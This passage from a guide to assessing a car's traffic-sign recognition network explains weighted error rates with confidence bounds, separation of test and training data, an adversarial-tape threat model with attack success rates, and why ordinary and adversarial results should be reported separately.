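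The developers count *passages*, meaning one car driving past one sign, because the dozens of frames from a single passage are nearly identical. Weather records and the fleet's logs give the share of passages in each condition. The developers collect extra passages in fog and night rain and weight the results by these shares.

| Condition | Share of passages | Tested | Misread | Error rate | Upper bound | Target |
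|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 97.9% | 20,000 | 40 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.3% |
| Fog | 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 3% |
| Night rain | 0.1% | 3,000 | 84 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3% |
| **Weighted total** | **100%** | **28,000** | **224** | **0.24%** | **0.29%** | **0.4%** |

The upper bound is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence. With an error rate *p* in *n* passages, it is approximately

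*p* + 1.645 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the weighted total, the square root becomes √(Σ *w*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *w* is each condition's share of passages and the sum covers all three conditions. Simply dividing 224 by 28,000 would give 0.8%, which is too high by a factor of more than three.

The sign reader meets its overall target but has not been shown to meet the one for night rain. Its measured error rate there is 2.8%, below the limit of 3%, but the true rate could easily be 3.3%. If 2.8% is right, the developers would need about 18,400 passages in night rain to show that the sign reader meets the target. Retraining the network on more images of night rain may well be cheaper.

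Rare content needs a separate entry, because nobody knows how often most of it occurs. The developers list 60 unusual scenes they have imagined or found in the logs, such as a lorry with a round "80" sticker on its back. The sign reader gets three of them wrong. The developers describe each error and judge how dangerous it is, but they don't report a 5% failure rate, because they chose the scenes for being difficult.

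### Keeping the test apart from the training

These results are useful only if the test images differ from the training images in the right ways. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a network trained on pictures rotated by 90 degrees may learn to handle that rotation and still fail at 45. If developers use the same method to make training and test data, they ask them to discuss whether the test images vary enough to reveal such failures.

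For the sign reader, the developers keep three things apart:

- *The signs.* If a sign appears in the training data, every photograph of it stays out of the test. Otherwise the network could recognise the hedge behind the sign.
- *The disturbances.* The training images had computed fog and were rotated by exactly 5, 10 or 15 degrees. The test uses photographs taken in real fog and signs on posts that lean at any angle up to 15 degrees.
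- *The attacks.* If the developers use adversarial training, they test with other attacks too, including stronger ones.

As a check, they test the network on new signs with fog added by the program they used in training. It misreads 0.9% of these, compared with 2.0% of signs in real fog. The 2.0% figure belongs in the assessment, since the lower one shows only that the network has learned to handle the program's fog.

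### The sign reader under attack

The second part starts with a threat model. The attacker wants cars to read a 30 sign as 80. He has bought a used car and copied its software, so he can study the whole network. He may put black or white tape on up to a tenth of the sign, as long as a driver can still read the sign, and he can't change the tape once it is up. The test doesn't cover stealing the sign, breaking into the car's computer or poisoning the training data, and the developers name the team responsible for each.

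The attacker can't choose the weather, so an arrangement of tape has to work in whatever conditions the cars meet. For each arrangement, the developers simulate a car passing the sign 1,000 times, with the same shares of clear weather, fog and night rain as in the first part. The attack succeeds if the network reads the sign as 80 in at least half of these simulations. The developers try three attacks on 500 signs that were not in the training data.

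| Attack | Signs on which it succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 random arrangements | 30 | 6% |
| Gradient search on one clear photograph | 110 | 22% |
| Gradient search over many distances, angles and kinds of weather | 190 | 38% |
| **At least one of the three** | **205** | **41%** |

The developers report the last row as the main result because an attacker can use whichever method works. They also report the other rows, which show how much the attacker gains from skill.

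The 41% is only a minimum for this threat model, and it comes from a simulator. The developers therefore print a random 40 of the 205 successful arrangements and put them on real signs on a closed track, where 26 work. This suggests these attacks would succeed on roughly 27% of signs on a real road.

### Why the two results should not be averaged

A single robustness score can hide how often a network fails in ordinary use. The sign reader is right in 99.76% of ordinary passages and resists the attacks on 59% of signs, for an average of 79.4%. Suppose another network is right in 94% of ordinary passages and resists the attacks on 65% of signs. Its average of 79.5% would rank it higher, although it misreads 25 times as many signs in ordinary use. In a fleet that passes a million signs a day, that is about 60,000 errors instead of 2,400.

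The average also gives developers the wrong incentives. Eliminating every ordinary error would raise the score by only 0.12 points. Preventing tape from causing an error on one more sign in a hundred would raise it by half a point, even if nobody ever taped a sign.

Weighting the two results by how often attacks occur would give an expected number of errors. But this needs the attack frequency that the catalogue requires, which nobody can reliably provide. The expected number also doesn't show where the errors happen, and a few hundred misreadings at one school crossing are a different problem from a few hundred spread over a continent.

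The developers therefore give each part its own target and report the results side by side. The sign reader needs to improve in night rain, and 41% is probably too high for any reasonable target on attacks. The developers could compare each reading with the limit stored in the car's map and use the lower of the two. Where the map is correct, this would stop the taped 30 sign from raising the car's speed. They would then need to repeat both parts of the assessment on the whole system. In ordinary use, an outdated map could make cars drive too slowly on a road where the limit has gone up, and an attacker who knows about the map would look for roads where it has no limit stored.
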